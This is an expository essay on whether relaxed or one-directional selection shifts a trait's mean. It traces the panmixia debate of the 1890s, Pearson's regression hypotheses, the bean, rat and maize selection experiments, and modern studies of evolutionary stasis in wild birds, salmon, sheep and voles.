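Romanes answered that the end of selection was a sufficient explanation. Once nothing removes the individuals that fall short of the average, he argued, they lower it a little further each time they breed. As stated, this is wrong, because the variations above the average survive too, and in the herd they exactly balance the ones below. Romanes took an argument that works once, for the survival-mean, and applied it again to the birth-mean, where it fails.

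Romanes had a better argument, based on cave crustaceans. Some of these animals have lost their eyes but kept the stalks that carried them. Selection is very unlikely to have acted on the stalks for longer than on the eyes, so Lloyd Morgan's view doesn't explain why the eyes deteriorated so much more. Romanes attributed the difference to complexity. He thought that because a compound eye has many parts that vary independently and have to work together, faulty combinations spread once nothing removes them, until the eye breaks down.

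This argument works because it has a premise that the argument about size lacks, which is that most random changes to a compound eye make it worse. Variations in the quality of an eye are therefore not balanced around the birth-mean, and in each generation the offspring see a little worse on average than their parents did. This is Darwin's "if" applied to how well an organ works instead of how large it is. Romanes gave no reason why variations in size alone would be lopsided, and only asserted that the same thing happens "in a lesser degree".

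Romanes also quoted Francis Galton, Darwin's cousin and a pioneer of the statistics of heredity. Galton compared the muscles of a strongly flying bird to the water in a leaky vessel, which stays at its level only as long as somebody keeps pouring. The comparison is a good one, but it depends on the birth-mean falling by itself when selection stops, which is what Lloyd Morgan wanted somebody to show.

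### Weldon's doubts and Wallace's reply

The zoologist W. F. R. Weldon asked for evidence of the first fall as well. He wrote to *Nature* on 3 May 1894, in answer to Romanes's request for objections. In *Panmixia*, Romanes thanked him for the prompt answer and said he wanted to make sure they understood each other on two or three points. Romanes died later that month, and Wallace discussed Weldon's letter at length on 28 June.

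According to Wallace, Weldon first argued that the survival-mean need not be above the birth-mean. If selection removes about as many individuals above the average as below it, as in the herd that lost both its slowest and its fastest horse, the two means coincide and ending selection changes neither. Wallace accepted this for colour, since predators take animals that are much too light or much too dark, but denied it for most other traits. He argued that nothing kills Circassian horses for being too swift or too hardy, so their survival-mean must be higher than their birth-mean.

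Weldon's second point was that nobody had shown panmixia at work in an actual case. The only case anyone had measured was the height of civilised Englishmen, and the predicted effects did not occur there. According to Galton's figures, Englishmen were slowly getting taller, although civilised life had presumably relaxed whatever selection once favoured a large body.

Wallace answered that war may have killed tall men faster than short ones. Old suits of armour show that medieval knights were rather short, and a tall knight was a larger target, carried more armour and overloaded his horse. After two centuries of comparative peace, tall men were surviving and the average height was rising. On this account, panmixia raised English height because selection had been removing the upper tail. Wallace used the same reasoning for the small cattle and sheep of cold mountain country. If their owners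 moved them to a milder climate and better pastures, their average size would increase a little.

Both cases have other explanations. Wallace himself allowed that healthier living may account for part of the increase in height, and better pasture makes animals grow larger whether or not selection has stopped. The armour argument could also explain the opposite result, because if height had fallen, Wallace could have said that selection used to remove short men. Panmixia predicts a direction only if there is independent evidence of which tail selection was removing, and Wallace's evidence for that was a guess about how knights died.

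Wallace's best cases came from domestic animals. Dogs, cats, cattle and horses often have patchy, lopsided markings. These markings occasionally appear in wild animals but never spread, so something must remove them. Wallace thought they were removed because animals need to recognise their own kind. Curled tails in pigs and some dogs were a similar case. Disuse can't produce a white patch, so these examples are clearer evidence than the wing bones of ducks, where he thought it impossible to separate panmixia from the effect of disuse on each bird during its lifetime. But he did not rule out that owners bred from patchy animals because they liked them, which would be another kind of selection.

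Weldon had also argued that the wide variation and frequent abnormalities in many species show that natural selection selects imperfectly. Wallace replied that selection works in bursts. Hunger, cold, disease and each kind of enemy reach their worst at long intervals, perhaps once or twice in a century. Imperfect animals may survive several easy years, until a hard winter removes those with weak digestion or a surge in enemies removes the slow. Wallace's reply is fair, and it makes Weldon's request for evidence harder to satisfy, because anyone measuring a species in easy years could find no selection.

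### Selection that never ends and never moves the mean

Weldon had pointed out how long species keep the same characters. If selection removes the slow horses in every generation, why don't horses get steadily faster? Wallace saw no difficulty, relying on Darwin's principle that selection produces only relative perfection. Once a species is good enough to maintain itself in its surroundings, its average stops changing, even though the less efficient still die in each generation, as the slow horses of Circassia do.

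This was the most important point in the exchange, because permanent selection is easy to confuse with a sustained shift in the mean. One-tail selection can be permanent without producing such a shift.

Wallace did not explain how this happens. Being good enough to survive doesn't by itself stop fast parents from having fast foals. Something must cancel the survivors' advantage between generations, and what happens when the wolves disappear depends on what that something is. Two imaginary herds illustrate the difference, both with a birth-mean of 60 km/h and a survival-mean of 61 km/h in every generation.

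In the first herd, all the variation comes from pasture, so heritability is zero and the survivors' foals average 60 again. If the wolves disappear, the adults average 60 instead of 61, and the average stays at 60 in later generations.

In the second herd, heritability is one half. The foals of the survivors would average 60.5, but some other cause makes every foal half a kilometre per hour slower, which brings the average back to 60. When the wolves are gone, that cause remains. The parents now average 60, their foals 59.5 and the next generation 59, and the decline continues for as long as the cause does.

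The first herd behaves as Lloyd Morgan expected, and the second behaves like Galton's leaky vessel. While the wolves are still hunting, both herds give the same two means every year, so nobody could tell them apart from those figures alone. That is why people who agreed that the slow horses die could keep up the dispute for so long. They also lacked a theory of how far the offspring of selected parents fall back, and towards what.

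### Pearson's two hypotheses

Galton had measured this falling back in families whose heights he recorded, where the children of very tall or very short parents were less extreme than their parents. According to Douglas Falconer's 1992 history of early selection experiments, quoted in *Most Fall Short*, this finding raised doubts about whether selection on a continuously varying trait could ever produce large and permanent differences. If offspring always slip back towards the average, perhaps selection only holds a population away from an average to which it would otherwise return.

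The statistician Karl Pearson made the doubt precise in 1896, in a paper on regression, heredity and panmixia. He asked whether selection that moves the mean also moves the focus of regression, the value towards which offspring fall back. An invented example about human height shows what follows from each answer. Men average 69 inches before selection begins, and sons keep half of their parents' difference from the focus. For simplicity, each wife is as tall relative to other women as her husband is relative to other men.

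Suppose first that the focus is fixed at 69 inches, the mean before selection began. Fathers who are 72 inches tall then have sons who average 70.5 inches. If only the sons who are 72 inches tall become fathers, their sons also average 70.5 inches, because on this hypothesis the grandfathers' height makes no difference. The average is still 70.5 inches after a hundred generations of this selection, which must continue forever just to keep the first generation's gain.

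When selection stops, the gain fades. If all the sons become fathers, whatever their height, the next generation averages 69.75 inches, and after four generations without selection the mean is within a tenth of an inch of 69. Four human generations take about a century, which is a very short time in evolution.

Suppose instead that the focus moves with the mean. The sons of the first 72-inch fathers still average 70.5 inches, but the next generation now falls back towards 70.5. When sons who are 72 inches tall become fathers, their own sons therefore average 71.25. Each further round of selection adds to the gain. When selection stops, parents no longer differ on average from their own generation, so the mean stays where it is. The breeder's equation, R = h²S, assumes that the focus moves, because it measures each parent from the mean of its own generation at birth.

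The herd example shows how quickly the two hypotheses' predictions diverge. In the table, wolves raise the parents' mean speed by 1 km/h in each of four generations and then disappear. The foals' mean speed differs from the focus by half as much as their parents' mean speed does.

| Generation of foals | Birth-mean, fixed focus | Birth-mean, moving focus |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 generation of selection | 60.50 | 60.5 |
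| After 2 | 60.75 | 61.0 |
| After 3 | 60.88 | 61.5 |
| After 4 | 60.94 | 62.0 |
| 1 generation after selection stops | 60.47 | 62.0 |
| 2 generations after | 60.23 | 62.0 |
| 4 generations after | 60.06 | 62.0 |

The columns are identical after one generation, so a single round of selection can't decide between them. With the fixed focus, the mean at birth approaches 61 under continued selection but never passes it, because at 61 the survivors average 62 and their foals fall back towards 60 by the full 1 km/h that the wolves added. Once the means settle at 61 and 62, slow horses still die in every generation but the average doesn't change, as with Wallace's constant horses. A fixed focus is therefore one possible source of the leak in Galton's vessel, but the water would stop falling when it reached the focus.

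That floor is the first reason Pearson's analysis does not support Weismann. With a fixed focus, a useless organ returns to the size it had before selection began to enlarge it, so it vanishes only if that size was zero. But under the same hypothesis, selection could not have built much of an organ from nothing, because the birth-mean can rise by at most h²S/(1 − h²) above the focus, a limit of 1 km/h for the herd. With a heritability of one half, a steady cull of the lowest tenth can raise the mean of a normally distributed trait by only about a fifth of a standard deviation, however many generations it lasts.

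The predicted speed is wrong too. If half of the gain disappeared in each generation, an organ would be most of the way back to its old size after four, but some useless parts have shrunk much more slowly. Romanes had taken casts of the feet of upland geese, which had presumably made little use of their webs for a long time. Relative to toe length, their webs were only a few per cent smaller than those of other species. He admitted that he could not explain why the end of selection had not shrunk them further.

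With a moving focus, panmixia produces even less of the decline Weismann predicted. When selection stops, the birth-mean doesn't fall at all, and the adult mean falls once, from the survival-mean to the birth-mean, and stays there. Adults in a population that had just entered a cave would have the same mix of good and bad eyes that its young had been born with before, and their descendants would still have that mix after a thousand generations in the dark.

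### Which claims hold up

Romanes, Wallace, Lloyd Morgan and eventually Lankester correctly agreed that if selection has been removing only the low tail, the average adult falls to the birth-mean when selection stops. The fall equals S, so it is small unless selection was severe or the trait varied widely. Weldon's objection doesn't refute this, but he was right that the argument required separate evidence for each trait that selection had been removing one tail and sparing the other. Neither Romanes nor Wallace had a measurement that showed this.

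Weismann was wrong that an organ can disappear through the end of selection alone. Its disappearance also requires variations that tend towards loss, as Darwin had said in 1872, and the modern version of that condition is biased mutation. Romanes was right that panmixia stops far short of eliminating an organ, and that complex organs should decay faster. The "force of heredity", which he said fades when selection no longer maintains it, was his name for the missing cause. Spencer's argument that variations cancel out is correct for a trait's mean at birth if its variations are balanced. His only mistake was to think this also ruled out the first fall.

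The threshold of 10 or 12% that mattered so much to Romanes could not settle why Darwin's ducks had small wing bones. Wallace pointed out that a duck that seldom flies may grow smaller wing bones in its own lifetime. Its offspring, which also seldom fly, will then have small wing bones too, without panmixia and without inheriting the effects of disuse. To separate these causes, somebody would have had to rear wild and tame ducks under the same conditions.

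Pearson's question also could not be settled by argument, and he left the choice between a fixed and a moving focus to experiment. A breeder would have to select a population in one direction for several generations, then stop and see whether the mean went back. A single generation of selection would not be enough, because the result would be the same under both hypotheses.

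## Breeding experiments on whether selection moves a mean for good

Over the following decades, breeders ran experiments on Pearson's question with beans, rats and maize, and their results at first seemed to contradict one another.

### Johannsen's beans

The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen tested Galton's finding that offspring keep only part of their parents' difference from the average. He used beans because they fertilise themselves. All the descendants of one self-fertilising plant make up a *pure line*, and its members soon become almost identical genetically. When a plant carries two variants of a gene, only about half of its offspring carry both. So after ten generations, a plant carries two variants of only about one in a thousand of the genes for which the first plant did.

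Johannsen selected large and small beans within each line and compared their descendants. After two growing seasons, large beans had not produced larger offspring than small ones from the same line, a result he published in 1903. Beans within a line still differed in size, but only because of growing conditions, so heritability was zero and selection had no effect.

Selection can still appear to work on an ordinary bag of beans. Suppose the bag contains equal numbers from two pure lines, one averaging 40 centigrams and the other 60, so the overall mean is 50. A grower sows the heaviest beans, which average 70, and four in five of them belong to the heavier line. Their offspring average 56, because each line returns to its own mean. The parents were 20 centigrams above the original mean and the offspring are 6 above it, which looks like Galton's partial inheritance. If the grower keeps selecting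 the heaviest beans, the lighter line disappears and the mean stops at 60.

On this view, selection sorts existing types and cannot go beyond the best of them. Castle and Phillips spent six years testing whether this was true of rats. In *Piebald Rats and Selection* (1914), they wrote that if the theory was true, selection without crossing was largely a waste of time, as Johannsen and the Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries maintained.

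### Castle's hooded rats

Hooded rats are white with a dark hood and a dark stripe along the back, whose width varies a good deal. William Castle and John Phillips graded each rat by how much pigment it had, from negative grades for the palest to +6 for an all-black animal. From October 1907 they bred two series from the same general stock. In each generation they bred only the darkest young in the "plus" series and only the palest in the "minus" series. By 1914 they had reared and graded more than 25,000 rats.

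The first 150 young in the plus series averaged 2.05, and none graded above 3. The darkest of the 471 young in the second generation, for which the breeders had added some new pairs, graded 3.75. By the twelfth generation, the average of 590 young was 3.94. Castle carried the series to generation 20, where the last 92 young averaged 4.61 (*Studies of Heredity in Rabbits, Rats, and Mice*, 1919). The mean of the minus series went from −1.00 to −2.70 in 17 generations, and the palest of its first 55 young had graded −2.00. Both means had therefore moved past the most extreme animals of the early generations, which could not have happened if selection had only sorted a few fixed types.

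The records also provide an answer to Pearson's question about the focus of regression. Parents of grade 3.75 appeared in successive generations of the plus series, so Castle and Phillips could compare the offspring of equally dark parents across generations.

| Generation | Mean of offspring of grade 3.75 parents | Mean of all offspring |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.75 | 2.73 |
| 6 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
| 8 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
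| 10 | 3.69 | 3.73 |
| 12 | 3.83 | 3.94 |

The middle column rose with the mean of the whole series, whereas a fixed focus would have kept it near 2.75. In generation 12, parents of grade 3.75 were paler than average, and their offspring were slightly darker than the parents. That last figure is based on only 35 young, but the trend appears throughout the table.

The size of the gains fits the breeder's equation too. In generations 4 to 6, the selected parents exceeded the generation before them by 0.58, 0.60 and 0.62 grades, or 1.80 in total. The mean of the offspring rose by 0.60 over those generations, so about a third of the selection differential passed to the offspring. The same calculation for generations 7 and 8 of the minus series gives almost the same fraction.

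Castle and Phillips then reversed the selection. From the sixth minus generation, which averaged −1.56, they chose parents averaging −0.60. If offspring still regressed towards a value near zero, the young should have averaged closer to zero than their parents. Instead, the 118 young averaged −1.28, closer to the new mean. In the plus series, parents of grade 2.00 had offspring averaging 1.76 in the first generation but 2.36 after six generations of selection. The second average comes from only 17 young, but repeated tests in both series showed shifts in the same direction.

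Six generations of selection back towards zero brought the minus line's mean to −0.39, with one rat in six on the plus side. The breeders could move the mean in either direction, but it didn't return on its own when they stopped selecting.

By 1919 the minus rats had become so infertile that Castle had to breed from practically all the young he could get, which came close to a test of relaxed selection. Over four generations the means were −2.84, −2.89, −2.78 and −2.74. If heritability were one third and the mean regressed toward a fixed focus of −1.00, where the series began, it should have returned to about −1.6 in a single generation. The last two generations contained only 79 and 35 young, and many breeding pens produced none, so differences in fertility may have caused some selection. Even so, these figures are very hard to reconcile with a fixed focus.

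### What had changed in the rats

Castle first believed that selection was altering the gene for the hooded pattern itself. His critics replied that the gene was constant and that selection was accumulating other genes, called *modifiers*, that made the pigmented area larger or smaller. Both explanations predict the same means in a selected line, so Castle used crosses to distinguish between them.

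A rat is hooded only if it inherits the hooded variant from both parents. When a hooded rat mates with a wild one, none of the offspring are hooded, but about a quarter of the grandchildren are. The hooded grandchildren get both copies of the hooded variant from the selected line, but about half of their other genes come from the wild rat. A second cross with wild rats raises the wild share to about three quarters, and a third to seven eighths. The difference between the plus and minus races should survive these crosses if selection had changed the hooded gene, but should fade if selection had changed the modifiers, because wild genes replace them.

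The effect of selection faded when the selected rats were crossed with wild rats. Plus-race rats that would have produced young of about grade 3.75 within their own race had hooded grandchildren averaging 3.17 after one wild cross, 3.34 after two and 3.04 after three. The minus race changed far more. Grandchildren of rats graded −2.75 averaged −0.38 after one cross, +1.01 after two and +2.55 after three. After the third cross, the gap between the races had shrunk from about six grades to half a grade.

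Castle accepted that selection had mostly changed the "residual heredity", meaning the rest of the rat's genes. He still thought, contrary to his critics, that selection could permanently change such a character, but he agreed with them that nobody had shown it to change a single gene. This is a fair reading of his results, because the new means lasted as long as the combination of genes stayed together, and crosses with wild rats broke up that combination.

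### A century of selection on maize

In 1896 the chemist Cyril Hopkins began an experiment at the University of Illinois to test whether selection could change the composition of maize kernels. *Phenotypic Response to Selection for Protein in Maize Kernels* (Heller, 2018) reports that Hopkins analysed 163 ears of the variety Burr's White. He founded four lines, from the 24 ears highest in protein, the 24 highest in oil, the 12 lowest in protein and the 12 lowest in oil. According to *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007), the breeders then selected once a year in each line, keeping about one ear in five for most of the experiment. More recently they have kept the best 12 of 60 or more.

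The starting population had 8–12% protein, according to *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection*. Heller puts the high-protein line at about 30% protein by 2017, after 116 generations of selection. The high-oil line rose from 4.7% oil to 21.8% in 2000 and was 20.6% in 2010, when the breeders last grew it. After only 61 generations, both high lines had passed every unselected strain of maize.

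The downward lines stopped changing earlier. In *Illinois chemical strains* (Maize News Letter), the breeders reported that the low-oil line had about 1% oil by 1949. Its oil later fell too low for their method to detect. The low-protein line settled at roughly 4 to 5% protein. Both lines also germinated poorly, so these levels may be close to the least oil and protein a maize seed needs to live.

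Accounts differ on whether the high-protein line is still responding to selection. Dudley and Hill both describe progress over 100 generations, but Heller finds no upward trend in the annual means since 1978. These accounts can both be right. Dudley's evidence includes side-by-side plantings of stored seed, which had 22.8% protein in generation 67 and 26.9% in generation 99, and the line could have made most of that gain before 1978. The ears still vary as much as ever, so the halt differs from the one in the low-protein line, where the variation had shrunk.

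### Reversing and relaxing the maize lines

After 48 generations the breeders split each line and selected part of it in the opposite direction, to see whether any useful variation was left. There was some reason to doubt that any was, because by generation 17 every ear in each line traced back through its mothers to a single founding ear, although many plants had supplied pollen.

| Line | Protein at the reversal, 1947 | Later protein |
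|---|---|---|
| High protein, selected for less | 19.2% | About 5%, with no further fall in the last 32 of 64 generations |
| Low protein, selected for more | 5.1% | 17.6% in 2015, still rising |

The high line fell below the original 11%, and the low line rose well above it. Neither could have done so if the first 48 generations had eliminated the genetic differences within each line.

Breeders later tried to reverse the low-protein line after 93 generations of selection for low protein, but 16 generations of selection for more protein produced no gain. In 2008, nine ears suddenly had far more protein than the rest. Heller attributes them to seed or pollen from another line and went back to stored seed from before the mix-up. A 2021 review, *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding*, concludes from the reversals at generation 48 that the response to selection is hard to exhaust even in a closed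 population. The 16 generations without gain suggest that long selection in one direction can nearly exhaust it.

In the high-protein line, selection for less protein still worked after 100 generations. In 2015, Heller grew two lines selected this way beside plants from their founding seed. Protein was 29.2% in the plants from the founding seed, 24.8% in one reversed line and 13.7% in the other. Genetic data suggest that an accidental cross contributed to the larger drop, so the smaller drop is more reliable evidence.

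The maize records contain little about relaxed selection. Heller pooled seed from the line that had gone from high protein to low, and grew it for one generation without selecting the parents. Its protein content did not change detectably, though it should have risen if there were a fixed focus near 11%. The rats provide the better test, because the maize result covers only one generation, grown in a different year from its parents.

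### How many small genes reconcile the results

Selection worked in only some of these experiments because Johannsen's beans had no heritable differences within a line, while the rats and maize had plenty. That doesn't yet explain how a population can reach values that none of its founders had.

Suppose 100 genes affect the amount of protein, each with a "plus" variant that adds a little and a "minus" variant that adds nothing. A plant has two copies of each gene, so it can carry up to 200 plus variants. If a quarter of all copies are plus variants and they combine at random, the average plant carries 50, with a standard deviation of about 6. The best of 10,000 plants would have only about 75. But high-protein plants have their plus variants at different genes, and crossing them can combine those variants in their offspring. Once selection has raised the share of plus variants from a quarter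 to a half, the average plant carries 100, which is eight of the original standard deviations above the old mean. All of these variants were present at the start, but no plant had so many of them.

With n genes of equal effect and a share p of plus variants, the highest possible value lies √(2n(1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the starting mean. This is about 24 for the 100 genes but only 2.4 for a single gene. With one gene, one plant in sixteen already has the highest value, so selection would soon be unable to raise the mean any further.

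The number of genes behind the Illinois lines' response is less certain. From the breeding records, Dudley estimated 54 genes for oil and 122 for protein at generation 76, then 69 and 173 at generation 90. The estimates rose because the lines had kept responding, so they aren't independent evidence of why the lines responded. Gene mapping is better evidence. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that at least 50 regions of the genome contributed to the difference between the high-oil and low-oil lines, and that none accounted for more than 2% of it.

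Dudley also discusses what could have prolonged the response. When the breeders began adding nitrogen fertiliser in generation 53, the gain in the high-protein line nearly doubled, from 0.14 to 0.26 percentage points a generation, presumably because the plants could now make use of variants for high protein. Some variants may matter only in combination with others, so a change in one gene can let selection begin to act on another. New mutations can also prolong a response. *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection* describes flour beetles whose pupae grew steadily heavier through 130 generations of selection, with only a small loss of genetic variation, and presents new mutations as the best explanation.

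The same article qualifies Johannsen's result. Breeders selected for respiration rate in canola plants that started out genetically uniform, and found significant changes after five generations. The article points to *epimutations*, which are heritable changes in how genes work without changes to the DNA sequence. A pure line therefore does not respond to selection until new heritable differences arise in it. Johannsen's central point, that selection does not change the race where the environment causes the variation, still holds. Castle (1922) endorsed it in *Genetic Studies of Rabbits and Rats*.

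### How much slower culling would have been

The rat and maize experiments show that selection can move a mean for good. But the breeders kept the best individuals rather than just discarding the worst, so the results don't show how fast the mean would move if only the low tail were removed.

The formula behind the truncation table gives a selection differential of 1.40σ for keeping the best fifth of a normally distributed trait and 0.195σ for discarding the worst tenth, about a seventh as much. The high-protein line gained about 19 percentage points in its first hundred generations. At a seventh of the speed, it would have gained an estimated 2 to 3 points and reached 13 or 14% protein instead of 30%. The full gain would have taken about 700 generations, or 700 years at one maize crop a year.

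This estimate assumes that heritability and spread would have changed in the same way under both methods, but they probably wouldn't have. A breeder who keeps 54 ears out of 60 loses fewer gene variants by chance than one who keeps 12, so more variation would remain for later generations. Mutation would also have had much longer to add new variants over 700 years. Both effects would make culling somewhat more effective than estimated.

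The estimate also assumes a relative cut-off. A fixed cut-off, set in 1896 to exclude the lowest tenth of the ears, would have raised mean protein by about 1.5 percentage points over a hundred generations, to roughly 12.5%. This calculation uses a standard deviation of about one percentage point, based on Dudley's figures for the original population, and a heritability of one half, which is well above the 0.07 to 0.12 measured in the high-protein line around the time the fertiliser came in. Some ears of Burr's White had nearly 12.5% protein when Hopkins first analysed them.

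## Why a mean can stay put under one-directional selection

Breeders shifted the protein content of maize for a century, but many wild populations hardly change under selection that looks just as consistent. Body size is the usual example. Bonnet, Wandeler and colleagues (2017), in *Bigger Is Fitter?*, point out that natural and sexual selection favour larger individuals almost everywhere, and that the heritability of body mass averages 0.33 across 151 estimates. The breeder's equation, R = h²S, therefore predicts that body size should increase rapidly. Species do tend to get larger over geological time, but orders of magnitude more slowly.

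Biologists call this the *paradox of stasis*. It is the same puzzle as Wallace's about the horses of Circassia, but researchers can now follow individual animals for life and work out their family trees from DNA. At least four things can hold a mean still during selection, and they can look alike to someone who observes only which individuals die.

### Early birds and well-fed birds

In many bird species, pairs that breed early in the season raise more young than pairs that breed late. Breeding date is also heritable, so birds should breed earlier over the generations, but they don't. Trevor Price, Mark Kirkpatrick and Stevan Arnold offered an explanation in *Directional Selection and the Evolution of Breeding Date in Birds* (1988), developing an idea from Darwin and the geneticist Ronald Fisher. Being well fed makes females both breed earlier and raise more young. Their good condition isn't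 inherited, so their success doesn't make genes for early breeding more common.

An invented example shows how inaccurate this can make the breeder's equation. Suppose good feeding makes a female lay five days earlier than average and hunger makes her lay five days later. Her genes also shift the date five days earlier or later, and half the females of each genetic type are well fed. Well-fed females raise six young and hungry ones raise two, regardless of when they lay.

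If we count each mother once for every chick she raises, the mothers' mean laying date is 2.5 days earlier than the mean of all females. Half of the variance in laying date is genetic, so the equation predicts a shift of 1.25 days a generation, or almost two weeks after ten generations. Anyone who counts chicks will find this apparent selection for early laying every year, but the actual shift is zero because the well-fed females, who leave three quarters of the young, carry the same mix of early and late genes as the hungry ones.

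In the 1988 model, the breeding date also matters because there is a best time to breed. Less obviously, the average bird in the model breeds later than that. Hadfield and Reed (2022) explain why in *Directional selection and the evolution of breeding date in birds, revisited*. Well-fed birds breed too early and hungry birds too late, so selection favours genes for later breeding among well-fed birds and for earlier breeding among hungry ones. The well-fed birds leave more offspring, so selection among them has more effect, and the whole population shifts later.

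Hadfield and Reed also found a weakness in the model. If the best date is the same for every bird, breeding early when well fed is a mistake, and selection should remove the habit. Breeding date would then no longer be correlated with food, and the false appearance of selection would vanish. They show that the explanation still works if well-fed birds gain more from breeding early. If responding to food also has a drawback, however, the average bird should breed earlier than the best date, not later. The general point still holds, but it needs a reason why well-fed birds breed early, which the original model left out.

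Experiments haven't settled how much of the advantage of early birds comes from their condition. In *Revisiting Price et al. 1988* (Sridhar 2017), Price described attempts to test this. Some researchers refrigerated eggs to delay hatching without changing the parents' condition. Others plucked feathers from adults to change their condition. Price called the results very inconclusive, though some suggested that condition and date both matter. He still thought that the same thing happens with most traits that depend on condition, including body size. Clutch size may be another case. According to *Directional Selection and Clutch Size in Birds* (1990), it is heritable and under selection to increase in many populations, yet several long-term studies found no increase.

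Family trees offer a way to test the explanation without touching the animals. The breeder's equation starts from the covariance between fitness and the trait. We can replace the trait with the breeding value, which researchers estimate from the resemblance between relatives:

R = Cov(w, breeding value)/w̄

This version leaves out any advantage that comes from food alone. In the invented birds it gives zero, which is correct.

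O'Sullivan, Aykanat and colleagues (2019), in *Evolutionary stasis of a heritable morphological trait in a wild fish population*, compared predicted and estimated genetic change in the length of Atlantic salmon in the west of Ireland. They used DNA to match returning adults to their parents and count how many offspring of each of 1,185 females came back from the sea. An extra standard deviation of length raised a female's number of returning offspring by about 23% of the average, and the heritability of length was also 0.23. From these figures, the breeder's equation predicted that mean length would rise by 0.05 standard deviations a generation. The covariance between the number of returning offspring and breeding values for length predicted a change of −0.004, and the estimated genetic change was 0.002.

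These figures are what we would expect if good conditions made some salmon both large and successful, but the estimates are too imprecise to prove it. The plausible range for the change predicted by the breeder's equation is just above zero to 0.10, which overlaps the range for the observed change, −0.03 to 0.04. The study also covers only about three generations, in which even the predicted rise would have been small.

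A trait's mean can also change under selection without any genetic change. Blue tits in Corsica lay significantly earlier than they did 40 years ago, and their laying date is heritable and under directional selection. Biquet (2022), in *Phenotypic plasticity drives phenological changes*, attributes the shift to *plasticity*, the ability of individuals with the same genes to develop or behave differently in different conditions. Plasticity can also hide a genetic change, so a constant mean does not prove that the genes have stayed the same.

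### Selection that pushes back

A trait can help an animal at one stage of life and harm it at another. Schluter (1991) lists examples from several species. Larger Darwin's finches survive better as adults but worse as juveniles, and song sparrows with longer beaks survive better as juveniles but lay fewer eggs or raise fewer young. If the harm equals the benefit, S over the whole lifetime is zero, even though a study of one stage would find strong selection.

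The Soay sheep of St Kilda, a group of islands off western Scotland, show how hard it is to tell whether opposing selection pressures are equal. Researchers have followed individual sheep there since 1985. *An early-life survival and reproductive trade-off shapes selection on body size* (Janeiro, Henshaw and colleagues, 2025) reports that heavier female lambs are more likely to survive their first winter, but also more likely to become pregnant in their first autumn, at five to six months old. For a lamb of average weight, pregnancy cuts the chance of surviving the first year from 50% to 24%. Only 36 of 914 recorded early pregnancies produced a lamb that lived to the following April.

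Early pregnancy only slightly weakens selection for heavier lambs. An extra kilogram raises a lamb's lifetime success by about 29% of the average when early pregnancy is left out, and by 26% when it is included. The risk depends on crowding. When there are few sheep, almost all the lambs survive, pregnant or not, but when there are many, pregnancy is often fatal. Selection still favours heavier lambs overall, so something other than early pregnancy must explain why the lambs have become lighter over the years, after allowance for crowding.

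Horns in the same sheep are a better example of opposing selection that holds a trait in place. Some rams have full-sized horns and others have small, deformed ones called scurs, and a single gene accounts for most of the difference. The University of Edinburgh's *Evolution and Genetics* reports that rams with at least one copy of the normal-horn variant father more lambs each year, while rams with at least one copy of the other variant live longer. A ram with one copy of each has both advantages.

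Neither variant can replace the other when mixed rams leave the most offspring. Suppose, using invented figures, that rams with two normal-horn copies leave 80% as many offspring as mixed rams, and rams with two scurred copies leave 40%. The normal-horn variant then settles at three quarters of all copies. If it becomes more common than that, more rams have two copies of it and die young, so its share falls again. The average horn size therefore stays the same, even though large-horned rams win most of the matings every autumn.

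Opposing selection can even reverse the genetic change unnoticed. Bonnet and colleagues studied ten years of records of snow voles, small rodents of the high Alps. Heavier voles survived better and had more young, with a selection differential of 0.86 grams. Heritability was 0.21, and the breeder's equation, adjusted for generation length, predicted a gain of 0.17 grams a year. The voles' mean weight changed by only 0.08 grams a year, too little to distinguish from no change.

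The genetic change estimated from the covariance between fitness and breeding values was instead a loss of 0.29 grams a year. A second method gave a much smaller loss, 0.07 grams a year, with a plausible range that just included zero. Genes for heaviness made no clear difference to adults, but they lowered a juvenile's chance of surviving the winter. Bonnet and colleagues suggest that a vole that will be large as an adult takes longer to grow up, and is more likely to be still growing when the snow comes. They acknowledge that this is partly speculation.

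Two things hid the genetic decline in weight. Voles in good conditions were both heavier and more successful, so heaviness looked like an advantage. Conditions also seem to have improved during the study, perhaps because vole numbers fell and each had more to eat, and this offset the genetic decline. The snow voles therefore show both opposing selection and the problem of the well-fed birds, and the ordinary measurements gave the wrong direction for the genetic change.

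Price doubts that opposing selection is a common explanation. He complained to Sridhar that biologists who find persistent directional selection assume there must be an unmeasured disadvantage elsewhere in the animal's life, and he was "pretty certain" that usually there isn't. The lamb evidence partly supports his view, because researchers who looked for a disadvantage found one that was real but much too small. The horns are clear evidence against it, but they depend largely on one gene, unlike most traits.

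### A downward push from mutation

Suppose now that the selected differences are inherited and that nothing opposes them, but that offspring tend to come out a little lower than their parents' genes would suggest. This is the leak in Galton's vessel, and its usual cause is mutation, which is more likely to damage a complex organ than to improve it. Write b for this downward push in each generation. The birth-mean then changes by h²S − b, and it stays where it is when

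h²S = b

The effect on the mean depends on the cut-off. Suppose a herd has a mean speed of 60 km/h, a standard deviation of 5.3 km/h and a heritability of one half, and wolves catch every horse slower than about 53 km/h. At first they catch the slowest tenth, and selection alone would raise the mean by about 0.5 km/h a generation. Suppose also that mutation lowers the mean by b = 0.05 km/h a generation, less than a thousandth of the horses' speed. As the mean rises, the selection differential S shrinks. When S has fallen to 0.1 km/h, h²S equals b and the mean stops rising at about 66.3 km/h, although wolves still catch roughly one horse in 150.

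This balance is stable. If a few lucky years raise the mean further, even fewer horses die, so mutation outweighs selection and the mean comes back down. With a fixed cut-off, even a tiny downward effect of mutation is therefore enough to stop the mean from rising.

If wolves always take the slowest tenth instead, selection keeps adding about 0.5 km/h a generation and mutation keeps subtracting 0.05, so the mean keeps climbing unless b grows. It probably does grow as fast variants become more common, even if mutations do no damage. Suppose that 100 genes affect speed, each with a fast and a slow variant, and that each variant mutates into the other at the same rate. When half of all copies are fast, the changes cancel. When selection has made nine tenths of them fast, mutation turns fast copies into slow ones nine times as often as the reverse, because there are nine times as many fast copies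 to change.

Lynch and Menor (2025), in *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection*, worked out where the mean comes to rest when there is also a best value of the trait. They used mathematical approximations and computer simulations of a population that reproduces without sex. The resting place is a weighted average:

resting mean = (κ × best value + value under mutation alone)/(κ + 1)

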